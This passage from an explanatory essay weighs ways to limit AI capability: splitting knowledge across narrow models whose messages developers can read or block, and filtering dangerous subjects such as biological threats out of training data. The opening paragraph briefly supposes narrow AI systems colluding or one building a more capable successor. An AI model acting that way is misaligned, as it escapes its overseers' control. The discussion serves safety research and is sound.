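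The condition "by itself" matters because splitting breadth among models does not limit what they can do together. The paper warns that narrow systems with complementary skills might collude if they pursue goals, or that one of them might find a way to build a more capable successor. A user could also connect them deliberately. A program that sent each question to the right narrow model could reach the routed ceiling, and if the models exchanged messages, they could approach the team ceiling.

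If knowledge is split between two narrow models, they have to send each other messages to combine it, and a developer can read, limit or block those messages. In one broad network, a chemist's fact and a virologist's fact can combine without leaving any readable trace. Splitting the knowledge is useful even if the combined system knows as much as a broad one.

Training a model on only one field reduces its performance. The same paper notes that learning systems benefit greatly from varied training, because knowledge in one field supports reasoning by analogy in another. The size of the loss is uncertain, because the general models that beat the neuroscience-only ones on BrainBench were also larger. But a model trained only on geometry would have lacked the number theory behind the counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

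### Leaving a field out

Filtering is a more modest approach in which the developer removes text about a few dangerous subjects before training begins and keeps most of the model's breadth. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological threats and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. The resulting models had little knowledge of the subject and were resistant to acquiring it through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of relevant text. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

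The filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt. A filtered model with a search engine might therefore recover much of it, unless someone also restricts what the model can look up.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove a whole profession's knowledge from language models by filtering their training data, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Filtering individual tokens did less damage to the abilities they wanted to keep than filtering whole documents, and token filtering worked better as models grew. Their largest filtered models handled medical text about as poorly as unfiltered models trained with thousands of times less computation.

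These results suggest that filtering is practical for a subject with fairly clear boundaries, but they don't show that it can limit a model to a human-like range of knowledge. A model with specialist knowledge of 50 fields would still have 45 after a filter removed five, far more than any person has. Conjecture's swap test would need filters for nearly everything. A model might also infer some of what was filtered out, as GPT-3.5 did with the hidden cities, though it had thousands of statements to work from.

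Filtering out one field may be enough to guard against a particular danger. In the five-step project, a model that lacks one of the five fields succeeds with probability 0.9⁴ × 0.01, or less than 1%, compared with 59% for the full model. Anyone who wants to finish the project then has to find the missing knowledge elsewhere. If that means recruiting a specialist, the project again depends on a person who can refuse.

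The same filter also makes the model less useful to people with good reasons to ask. A model without virology can't help design a vaccine, and one without medicine could not have connected a patient's bleeding gums to a gastric bypass. Developers could keep a complete model for approved users, but someone would have to decide who gets access, and that model would still have the breadth the filter was supposed to remove.
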